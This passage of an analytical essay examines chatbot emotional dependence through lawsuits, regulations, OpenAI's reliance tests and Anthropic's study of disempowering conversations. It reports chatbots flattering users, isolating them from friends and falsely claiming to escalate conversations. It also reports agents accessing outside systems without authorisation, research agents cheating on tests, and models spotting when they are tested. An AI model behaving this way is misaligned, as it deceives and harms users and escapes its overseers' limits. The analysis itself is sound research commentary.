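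Chatbots differ from Instagram in ways that help both sides. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but ChatGPT writes its own replies, so OpenAI would find it harder to use this defence. However, design and content are easier to separate on Instagram, where an endless feed works the same way whether it shows recipes or dangerous diets. When a chatbot tells Owen that his friends don't deserve him, that sentence is both the content and the main evidence that the design is flawed.

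State attorneys general can avoid part of this difficulty by suing over what a company told its customers. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company described harmful products as safe. A state generally doesn't have to prove that such a claim caused a particular person's death, which makes it easier to bring a case about people like Owen.

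Dependence is one of many themes in these suits, which emphasise violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. The attorneys general cite sycophancy and the imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI replies that it has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break.

The same suits cover AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Nearly everyone would call an agent that deceives its user an alignment problem, even under the narrowest definition. So dependence may still be an alignment problem even though consumer law can deal with it, and the more useful question is whether consumer law or alignment work can do more about it.

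### What regulators require

Regulators can also set rules before anyone sues. Five measures show how differently they have approached the problem:

- In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.
- California passed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.
- New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.
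- Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's owner, in 2025.
- China published draft rules on human-like services in December 2025 and adopted rules in 2026.

| Measure | Scope | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies | Explain how they test companions, profit from engagement and protect children | None, because the inquiry only gathers information |
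| California's SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's law | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
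| Italy's decision | Replika | Have a lawful basis for using personal data, explain that use clearly and check users' ages | A fine of €5 million |
| China's draft | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Watch for dependence and intervene; suggest a break after two hours; never make replacing social contact a design goal | Warnings, orders to correct faults, and suspension of the service |

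Only China's rules address dependence by name. The American laws mainly require disclosure and a response to suicidal users, and Italy punished Luka over privacy and age checks. An earlier version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

These differences matter for Owen, who talks to his chatbot from nine until midnight. If it counts as a companion in New York, it must tell him at nine and again at midnight that it isn't human. He already knows this, and the second reminder comes when he is about to close the app. California's rule on breaks does not apply to him because he is 27. Under China's draft, the service would have to suggest a break at eleven and look for signs that he was becoming dependent. To do that, it would have to monitor his emotions closely, which is an uncomfortable power to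 give to a company that profits from his attention, and perhaps to a government as well.

Regulators can also do harm by forcing sudden changes. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika that same month. It is unclear how far the order led to the removal, but users' distress afterwards suggests that regulators ordering a redesign should give the company time to warn users and phase in the change.

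### Why disclosure may not be enough

A rule that relies on reminders rests on poor evidence that people become attached to chatbots because they forget what they are talking to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support, some through diaries and repeated interviews. Participants worried about dependency, one-sided validation and privacy, but many kept using them. One said their main way of talking through their feelings was "a bot" and that they wouldn't wish this on anybody.

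The study had only 18 participants, all of whom already used chatbots for support, so it cannot show how often warnings fail. It does suggest that they might fail because reminding people that a chatbot is a machine does not give them anyone else to talk to. Several participants had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and others did not want to burden their friends.

This is also a problem for failure-to-warn claims, because a plaintiff usually has to show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. If people keep using a chatbot despite knowing the risks, the missing warning did not cause their dependence, and a company could cite research like Vecchione and colleagues' to argue this.

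A warning might still work through other people. According to Garcia, Sewell's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI. If the company had told his parents what dependence looks like, or how many hours he was spending with one character, they might have understood the problem months earlier. That argument supports parental controls for a 14-year-old, but it is much weaker for Owen, whose parents should not be reading his usage figures.

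### General assistants and companion laws

Laws on companion chatbots can also miss products that people become dependent on. New York's law applies to systems "designed" to simulate a relationship, and the maker of a general assistant can argue that it designed a tool for answering questions. California's law covers any chatbot capable of meeting social needs, unless it is used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may cover general assistants, though the wording is open to dispute.

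Vecchione and colleagues opened their study to users of purpose-built companions, but every participant used general assistants. Most began with work, study or planning and gradually moved into talking about their feelings, often without noticing. One could not remember how it had started. A law that classifies products by purpose will be hard to apply to a product whose purpose changes during use. Moreover, the dependent young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey mostly relied on chatbots for tasks.

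Product liability and general consumer law don't have this gap, because they apply whether or not a chatbot is called a companion. Legislators could also close it by basing duties on what a chatbot does over time. A company might have to offer a break, or stop sending notifications, once someone had spent many hours in personal conversation, whatever it called the product. But a threshold based on hours would also apply to Ruth, who has decided that she is happy with her companion, so the law should let her decline these measures.

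Any such rule should also take into account what people would lose. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants could not afford therapy at $200 or at a reduced rate. If companies responded to lawsuits by making chatbots refuse every personal conversation, that participant might have nobody to talk to. A court can weigh this loss when it compares a design's risks with its benefits, but legislators who hear mainly from bereaved families may find that harder.

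### Whether liability can change a trained model

The more serious weakness is that a judge can order a company to stop its chatbot from flattering vulnerable users, but the company's engineers would still have to work out how. OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT's memory or change a notification in an afternoon, but the chatbot's flattery came from training and persisted after the rollback of April 2025.

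The cases also include behaviour that probably nobody designed. Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing the conversation to a human, much as it had falsely told Brooks that it had sent a report to OpenAI's safety team. There may be no feature that could be removed to fix this. The claim that law can deal with dependence without new alignment research is therefore true of personas, memory and notifications, but doubtful for flattery and false reassurance.

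Defenders of the consumer-protection framing can reply that the law need not supply the method, since it often makes a manufacturer responsible for a result and leaves the engineers to achieve it. Suppose flattery earns a company an extra $30 million a year, and removing it would cost $10 million in research and retraining. Counting the lost income, removal would cost $40 million in the first year. If the company expects 20 lawsuits a year over the flattery, each with an even chance of costing it $5 million, it expects to pay $50 million a year for keeping it. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the company a financial reason to do the research.

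That is a strong reply, and it explains how a lawsuit could improve training even if no judge understood reward models. But it depends on harmed people being able to sue. If only five of the 20 have an injury that a court would compensate, the company expects to pay $12.5 million and keeps the flattery. It would also be tempted to fix only the conversations most likely to end in court. Liability should then lead to much better handling of suicidal users, but perhaps very little change for someone who has stopped seeing his friends.

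Fines and state suits could help people like Owen if someone can measure whether a chatbot is making its users dependent. Regulators can test a car's brakes by measuring its stopping distance, but they have no comparable test for a chatbot that someone uses every night for a year. Developing one would require much the same work that the alignment framing recommends.

Plaintiffs depend on that research too, because their case is stronger if they can name a safer design that was feasible at the time. In 2025 they could point to chatbots that handled self-harm better. For dependence, they would need a chatbot that remained useful without encouraging people like Owen to withdraw, and good evidence that it worked. If a developer built one, lawyers could cite it as a safer alternative in cases against competitors, and against the developer itself if it kept selling the old version. That could push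 the whole industry to improve, but it also gives each company a reason not to look too hard for a better design, or not to publish one it finds.

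## Late 2025 to 2026: developers' rules and tests for dependence

While families were suing OpenAI, the company was writing rules about dependence and testing its models against them. In October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties." *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes the announcement by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who said the section was about keeping people connected to the wider world and avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The section has root-level authority, the highest in the Model Spec, so neither businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor users should be able to switch it off.

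The Model Spec also covers the company's own motives. *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". By September 2026, the rule on relationships was blunter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest flagship model, states that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With teenagers, models should also refuse romantic role-play and never present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

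### What the rules change

Outsiders usually have to guess what a company wanted from its chatbot, but OpenAI has now stated this in writing. If the rule describes what the company really wants, a version of ChatGPT that encourages Owen to drop his friends is misaligned even under intent alignment, though xAI's jealous companion still is not.

OpenAI may mean what it wrote and still give other goals more weight. It published the new section in the same month that the head of ChatGPT set a target for daily users. The phrase "non-beneficial time-on-site" also leaves a lot to judgment, because someone has to decide whether Owen's three hours benefit him.

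A rule that users cannot switch off also applies to Ruth, who is content with her companion. The rule need not trouble her, because a chatbot can talk to her every night without encouraging her to give up other people. It would trouble her if OpenAI trained the model to suggest social activities every time she greeted it.

OpenAI treats dependence as a safety problem, alongside self-harm and psychosis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company addresses all three by retraining the model and by changing the product, for instance to suggest breaks or send sensitive conversations to a safer model. In practice, OpenAI therefore does some of what each framing recommends. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an earlier post from inside OpenAI, gives a reason for doing both. It attributes model behaviour to explicit design decisions and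 to the possibly unintended ways those decisions generalise.

But OpenAI separates dependence from what it calls alignment. The Astra card states the rule on dependency-forming relationships in a section about safe replies to users under 18. The card's alignment tests check, among other things, whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. This is weak evidence about which team has the staff and the budget, but it shows that OpenAI mostly treats dependence as a question of how a model should reply.

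### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's first published test of emotional reliance, from October 2025, worked roughly as follows:

1. Staff wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, which outside clinicians reviewed. It distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.
2. They assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations, choosing ones that were likely to draw a bad reply.
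3. The model wrote the final reply in each conversation.
4. An automated grader checked that reply against the guide.
5. The score was the share of replies that complied.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. In the approved reply, the chatbot thanks him, says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. The reply is kind and sensible, but the closing question invites him to continue the conversation.

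OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on this test and the October version scored 0.976, which means the share of bad replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers. These figures come from different conversations and starting points, so they needn't match, but the clinicians found a much smaller improvement.

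A score of 97.6% means that the grader found that share of the replies consistent with OpenAI's guide. It can't mean that experts would approve of 97.6% of them, because the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of their judgements across the mental health topics. OpenAI had also used its guides to teach the model how to respond, so the score partly measures how well the model learned the grading criteria.

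The fixed conversations have another weakness. The model writes only the last reply, so the test can't show whether its own earlier replies would have made matters worse. OpenAI has since added a version in which a simulated user answers back and the conversation can go in different directions. The grader then checks every message the model writes, and the score is the share of messages that break no rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for its August update of ChatGPT, gives these results:

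| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 91.1% |

OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance are all high, but the share of bad messages rose from 1.1% with the June model to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each message failed independently, the chance of at least one bad message in a conversation with 20 replies would rise from about 20% to 55%. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI deliberately makes the simulated users difficult, so neither figure describes typical use. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in emotional reliance between the two models. It does not give the number of simulated conversations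 alongside the scores, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test might have missed.

Scores from different reports are not comparable either. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant 92.4% for self-harm, but the August report gave it 81.6%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time. On a separate test for teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% for emotional reliance in August, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better in September.

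### How every reply can pass while Owen gets worse

Suppose Owen talks to a chatbot on 200 evenings. Each time he mentions a tiring day, and it answers warmly and suggests that he message Sam. A grader who reads any one evening's conversation will pass every reply, because none breaks the rule by encouraging him to give up his friends. But by the two hundredth evening, Owen has had almost no other company for months, and he scrolls past the suggestion about Sam.

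In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's measures in this area show only whether the model violated a policy. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what happens to the person. Like OpenAI's classifiers, these measures also miss problems that people never put into words.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to improve. OpenAI later reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations, but those concerned self-harm and suicide. The results also don't show how the safeguards work across many short conversations, since 200 short conversations are different from a very long one.

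A better test might simulate the 200 evenings, with the chatbot's memory carried over, and have the user mention his friends less and less. Testers could see whether the chatbot detects the change. They couldn't learn whether detecting it would help a real user, because whether a simulated Owen goes to the pub depends on how he was written. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users had the same limitation.

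Superficial wording can also mislead graders. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real Claude conversations, reports that its grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that trained a model against this grader might see reward hacking again, this time of a measure meant to protect users. The chatbot might keep making people's decisions for them and just add the phrase at the end.

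The study cites a test from elsewhere, HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues use to measure how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. This comes closer to measuring practical dependence than a test of emotional reliance does, but it too measures what the assistant does, not how its users are doing months later.

### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Usage data can show some of what simulations leave out. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale from none to severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of conversations, which protected users' privacy.

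The researchers were looking for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The ratings mostly measure the potential for this, since a transcript seldom shows what someone values. The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment and reliance. The table combines the study's figures with the rates The Decoder reported from it.

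| What the researchers rated | A severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 conversations |
| Attachment | The user doesn't know who they are without the AI | About 1 in 1,200 |
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | About 1 in 2,500 |
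| Deference to authority | The user submits completely to the AI's judgement | About 1 in 3,900 |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, one in 2,500 would be 40,000 conversations. These would come from fewer than 40,000 people, because someone heavily dependent on a chatbot presumably opens it more than once a day.

The researchers looked more closely at 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Some users asked for guidance on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Most users had some support from other people but felt that it had gaps. For roughly a quarter, that support had collapsed, while a smaller group relied on Claude despite having plenty of support. Among attached users, Claude most often served as a substitute therapist, and most were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented.

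About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so a company that judges its chatbot by the average conversation will give a lot of weight to coding and may miss the higher rate in personal conversations.

The study's definition gives sensible results for the two invented users. Owen has tried to cut back and failed, so he is acting against his own values, and if a chatbot has convinced him that his friends are selfish, his beliefs may be false too. Ruth may be strongly attached, but if she sees her situation clearly and it suits her, she is not disempowered. The researchers say that attachment, deference and lost skills need not be harmful in themselves. They also warn that an AI can disempower people by substituting its own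 values for theirs, even if it means well. This warning is relevant to any developer whose rule is to steer everyone towards human company.

Users' ratings depended on whether they had noticed the harm. They approved more often than usual when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, and much less often than usual when they had acted against their values, often with regret.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A standard reward model then selected the highest-scoring replies from larger and larger batches. If it gave disempowering replies lower scores, their share of the selected replies should have fallen as the batches grew, but it barely changed. The researchers conclude that developers may need to add empowerment to the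 training signal explicitly. This supports the alignment framing on scope, because a standard training objective left the behaviour in place and somebody would have to design a better one.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and other changes may explain it. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The data can't separate these explanations.

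The study's main limitation for understanding dependence is that the researchers saw each conversation on its own. They could count people who wrote that they couldn't cope without Claude, but they couldn't see someone's use grow from March to September. Seven of Owen's conversations from one week might have been in the sample, and each would have looked like a pleasant chat about Roman roads. The study also covers only Claude, although the researchers published their prompts and rating scales so others could test other chatbots.

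### What a bad score does to a release

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It had released the flattering GPT-4o without testing for this. It is unclear how much a bad result affects whether OpenAI releases a model. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.3% on emotional reliance, down from 99.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI reported that the drop was not statistically significant and that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it.

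The same thing happened in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, except that its self-harm score also fell, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI accepted that this drop was statistically significant but released the model the day it published the figures, again citing live experiments and promising to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. If a significant decline on self-harm did not delay a release, a smaller one on emotional reliance seems unlikely to.

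This somewhat resembles April 2025, when OpenAI trusted a live test over its testers' doubts. But that test measured what users liked, whereas these tests measured undesirable replies, which is an improvement. Live tests still have trouble measuring rare problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened attachment, or about 300 in a million. If the model answered 1.1% of those badly, there would be about three bad replies per million messages, and at 3.9% there would be about twelve. A few dozen false alarms per million messages could easily hide the difference.

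OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for severe risks, has three categories in the 2026 reports: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None covers dependence. By contrast, Astra's cyber capabilities meant that OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before its own staff could use the model widely. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and paused work that did not meet the new standards.

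There are fair reasons for treating the problems differently. The framework tracks new capabilities that could cause severe harm, and a chatbot can foster dependence without any new capability. OpenAI can also retrain a chatbot that encourages dependence a month after release, while a model that breaks into protected computer systems could do its damage on the first day. But without a threshold, OpenAI has not committed in advance to any level of dependence that would stop a release. Ifländer and colleagues' proposal for affective safety would require such limits.

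### When the rules cost money

In a 2024 report on GPT-4o, which AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) quotes, OpenAI wrote that a chatbot's ability to remember details "creates both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". A company can't remove that potential for dependence without making its product somewhat less compelling. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the October 2025 changes as a departure from OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

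The new rules annoyed some customers. Fortune reported in February 2026 that people who wanted to keep GPT-4o complained about GPT-5.2, partly because its safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. OpenAI was still retiring GPT-4o, which suggests it will accept some unpopularity. But these users were about 0.1% of the total, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep following the rules if that lost it a tenth of its customers.

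Advertising would make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a chatbot showed one advertisement every ten minutes and earned a cent for each. Owen's three hours a night would bring in 18 cents, or about $66 a year, and persuading him to spend his Thursdays at the pub would cost the company about $9 a year. No manager would ruin one man's social life for that amount, but with a million users like him it would be $9 million, and the manager would see only the total. The makers of companion apps have a harder problem because they sell relationships. They could still follow OpenAI's rule by offering a companion that acts glad, rather than sulking, when its user goes out.

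Outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping such a commitment unless they can study how people use its products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* concedes that the analyses laboratories publish often address questions the laboratories chose themselves. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage with its privacy-preserving tool. With users' consent, researchers in a programme like this could follow the same people for a year to see whether those who talk to a chatbot every night at the start still make plans with other people at the end.

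## 2026: what each framing puts first when safety work is scarce

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after its AI agents acted on outside systems without authorisation, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

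A researcher who spends the autumn on that problem can't also spend it on Owen. So developers must decide how much of their safety work should go to dependence, and the two framings lead to different answers.

### The framings side by side

Harmful dependence is a problem for alignment research under the alignment framing, while under the consumer-protection framing it is a problem for product design and law. Few people hold either view in its pure form, and the entries below are inferences from what supporters of each have argued.

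| | Alignment framing | Consumer-protection framing |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Why does training produce chatbots that weaken people's relationships or judgement? | Which features harm users, and what did the company know? |
| Measure of success | How users are doing months later, by their own considered standards | Fewer injuries and complaints, and compliance with the rules |
| Who must act | People who train and test models | Product managers, courts, regulators and legislators |
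| Users who come first | Those whose ratings reward replies that are bad for them | Children, people in crisis and misled customers |
| Remedy | New training objectives and longer tests | New defaults, age limits, warnings and compensation |
| Likely to be missed | Decisions made outside training, such as prices, notifications and closures | Slow harm from ordinary replies, with no injury a court would recognise |

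A regulator would probably start with someone like Sewell Setzer, who died at 14. An alignment researcher might learn more from Owen, although he has suffered far less. Owen rated the chatbot's replies highly and each one could pass inspection, so his case shows more clearly how training data can mislead a developer.

Neither framing would start with practical dependence, because people don't sue over a fading skill and Kirk and colleagues' proposal is about relationships. This neglect may be partly justified. *Who's in Charge?* does not count someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS as disempowered. It counts losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. A programmer who forgets some syntax has probably lost little compared with someone who can no longer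 decide what to say to a friend.

The measures of success also take different amounts of time to collect. A company can count complaints every week. If it follows users for a year, it will probably have replaced the model before the results arrive, and the researchers will have to argue that their findings apply to the new one.

### One decision: a chatbot that remembers more

Suppose a company builds a memory feature that lets its chatbot recall everything a user has told it over the past year. In a trial, users are more satisfied, but more of them say they have tried to use the chatbot less and failed. The company has to decide whether to release the feature.

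In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), Julian De Freitas says people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, though the relief is temporary. A chatbot that remembers a bereavement may well comfort someone better than one that has to ask about it again. But the same memories can make the chatbot harder to leave. Landes, in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, describes how running jokes and remembered details build up into an emotional routine.

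An alignment team would first examine how the model uses its memories. The model might bring up every complaint Owen has made about Sam, because he rates sympathy highly, or it might take into account that he asked in May for help cutting back. The team could give two groups of users the same memory feature but train the model differently for each, then compare how the groups were doing after three months.

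A product team would look at the settings and could leave memory off by default, let users delete what the chatbot had stored, exclude children, and ban notifications that use personal memories to draw people back. Landes reports that researchers at the University of Surrey recommend consulting users before changing a companion app and helping them cope with disrupted relationships. Both measures would matter here too, since the company might later withdraw the feature.

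Some invented figures show how the remedies could compare. Suppose the chatbot has a million users, 5,000 of them vulnerable, and one in five vulnerable users who have memory turned on becomes dependent because of it. Retraining would halve that rate. If memory is optional, only a fifth of all users turn it on, but four fifths of the vulnerable ones do, because they want it most.

| New cases of dependence | Memory on for everyone | Memory optional |
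|---|---|---|
| Present training | 1,000 | 800 |
| After retraining | 500 | 400 |

Making memory optional cuts its use by 80% but new cases by only 20%, so retraining prevents more. If vulnerable users were no more likely than others to turn memory on, making it optional would leave only 200 new cases and prevent far more than retraining. The company could find out who turns memory on within weeks but would need months to learn what retraining achieves, so it would make sense to release the feature as an option and run the training experiment among people who choose it.

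The alignment team could train the model well but overlook a marketing department that sends Owen a message at nine saying the chatbot has been thinking about his day. The product team might count every user who leaves memory off as a success, and overlook that memory could help a chatbot detect dependence even though it also makes dependence more likely. Without memory, a chatbot cannot notice that Owen hasn't mentioned Sam for six weeks.

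### A training failure that researchers can study now

Training on human feedback is already going wrong with real users, and dependence is one possible result. Researchers can use these cases to study what happens when a system influences the people judging it, while developers can still correct their mistakes. Casper made a similar case for near-term work in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares value chatbot failures mainly as evidence about training.

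The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* support this argument. When a chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing emphatically with what the person already suspected, and rarely by making things up. People then built on that agreement and came back for more, and few tested the claims against anything else. In most of the groups of conversations the researchers examined, the risk grew as the conversation went on. People in that position are poor judges of the chatbot, yet developers use their reactions as evidence of its quality. Anyone who hopes to keep a much more capable system honest through human ratings faces the same difficulty.

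But researchers can study this without making dependence a core priority, because they already study flattery. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked on ten failures, which they chose partly because other researchers study them widely. The list includes sycophancy, reward hacking, deception and power seeking, but not dependence. For sycophancy, they looked at whether a model gives way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A chatbot could do well on that and still fill all of Owen's evenings. Research on dependence would add most in cases like his, where the chatbot may say nothing false.

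### Whether the fixes carry over

It is unclear how much learning to prevent dependence would help with systems that deceive their developers or seek power. The closest experiment suggests that fixing one problem doesn't automatically fix another.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for instance by giving similar answers to the same question in different forms. These methods are attractive because they need few human labels. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models, and then tried seven consistency methods on them. Two methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But all seven made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

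Their explanation is that pressure to be consistent tends to remove behaviour that changes when a question is slightly reworded, and to strengthen behaviour that is already stable. A model may exploit a faulty test in one situation but not the next, while its habit of agreeing with people can persist however the question is worded. A developer who applies a method to a companion chatbot after seeing it work against reward hacking might therefore make the chatbot more flattering.

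This is evidence against assuming that one fix helps with everything, but it doesn't settle how far dependence research would transfer. Africa and Mani did not test deception or dependence, and their sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which is very different from telling Owen that his friends don't deserve him. Chen and colleagues also found that automated researchers could reduce all ten of their failures together in two larger models. That shows a developer can train against several problems at once when it measures all of them, but not that fixing one problem would fix the others.

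Detection methods may carry over better than training methods. Williams and colleagues' model harmed only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so, and it looked normal on standard tests. Learning to find such selective behaviour would give researchers practice in looking for a model that behaves well in most situations and badly in a few. That practice would have limits, because Williams and colleagues' model was not trying to avoid discovery. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so could behave well whenever it was being tested.

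### Easy wins

Critics of near-term work also worry that companies will fix the easiest problems and present the results as progress on safety in general. Customers can see that a chatbot has become less flattering, and a company can publish a chart of the improvement. OpenAI's chat models scored well on emotional reliance in the same summer that its agents were reaching outside systems, so we can evidently infer little about one problem from a high score on the other.

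The win may also fall short by its own standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes surface sycophancy, which developers can fix with simple penalties, from a deeper kind. A company might stop its chatbot from calling every idea brilliant but not from habitually taking Owen's side.

Chen and colleagues' study shows how cheap some of these wins have become. Their automated researchers were Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

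The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also needed good tests. When they optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so the team gave them three to five tests for each failure and kept another hidden. The team still had to exclude 2.4% of the runs for cheating, such as building training data that imitated the test.

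Nobody has three to five good tests of whether a chatbot makes people dependent over a year. If automated researchers can soon handle most failures that have such tests, the work on dependence that remains scarce will be following real users over time and deciding what to measure. Psychologists can do much of this work, so research on dependence may compete less with research on deception than it seems to. It would still compete for money, access to user data and the attention of whoever approves a release.

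The worry about easy wins is a good reason to report results on dependence separately and describe them modestly, but a weak reason not to do the work, because it applies to every failure with a published score, including deception.

### Users who oppose a model's withdrawal

Another argument for core status, drawn from the protests over GPT-4o, is that people who become attached to a model may resist when its developer tries to correct or withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six more months after the first complaints. The delay probably did limited damage because the model's main fault was flattery, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if a model had a hidden tendency to sabotage its developer's work.

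But attachment explains only part of the resistance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and 402 of them, about 27%, showed personal attachment, such as companionship. Many people had built their work around the model's quirks and found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Paying customers saw the withdrawal as a violation of their right to choose their tools. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the reaction as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but these posts suggest that it was often both, or only the assessment.

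The campaign was organised as well as emotional. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 6,262 posts, about 11% of those it could code, as being about collective action. So preventing emotional dependence would probably have made the protest smaller and less anguished without ending it. Longer notice and better replacements, which a product team can provide, might have had the same effect.

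User protest also seems unlikely to stop a company from withdrawing a dangerous model in an emergency. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users complained that its replacement felt cold, but nobody was claiming that GPT-4o was about to cause a disaster. The previous April, the company had withdrawn a flattering update within days, although people in the trial had liked it. The most dangerous model may also be one that the company has not yet released, which would have no attached users to defend it. The concern about protest is stronger for a model that millions of people have used for years and whose fault is hard to demonstrate to them, because they would have to weigh a technical report against their own good experiences with a companion.

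### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument connects dependence with the loss of human control over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour, thought and cooperation.
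2. As AI replaces people in these roles, the systems need them less, and voting and consumer choice lose force too.
3. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
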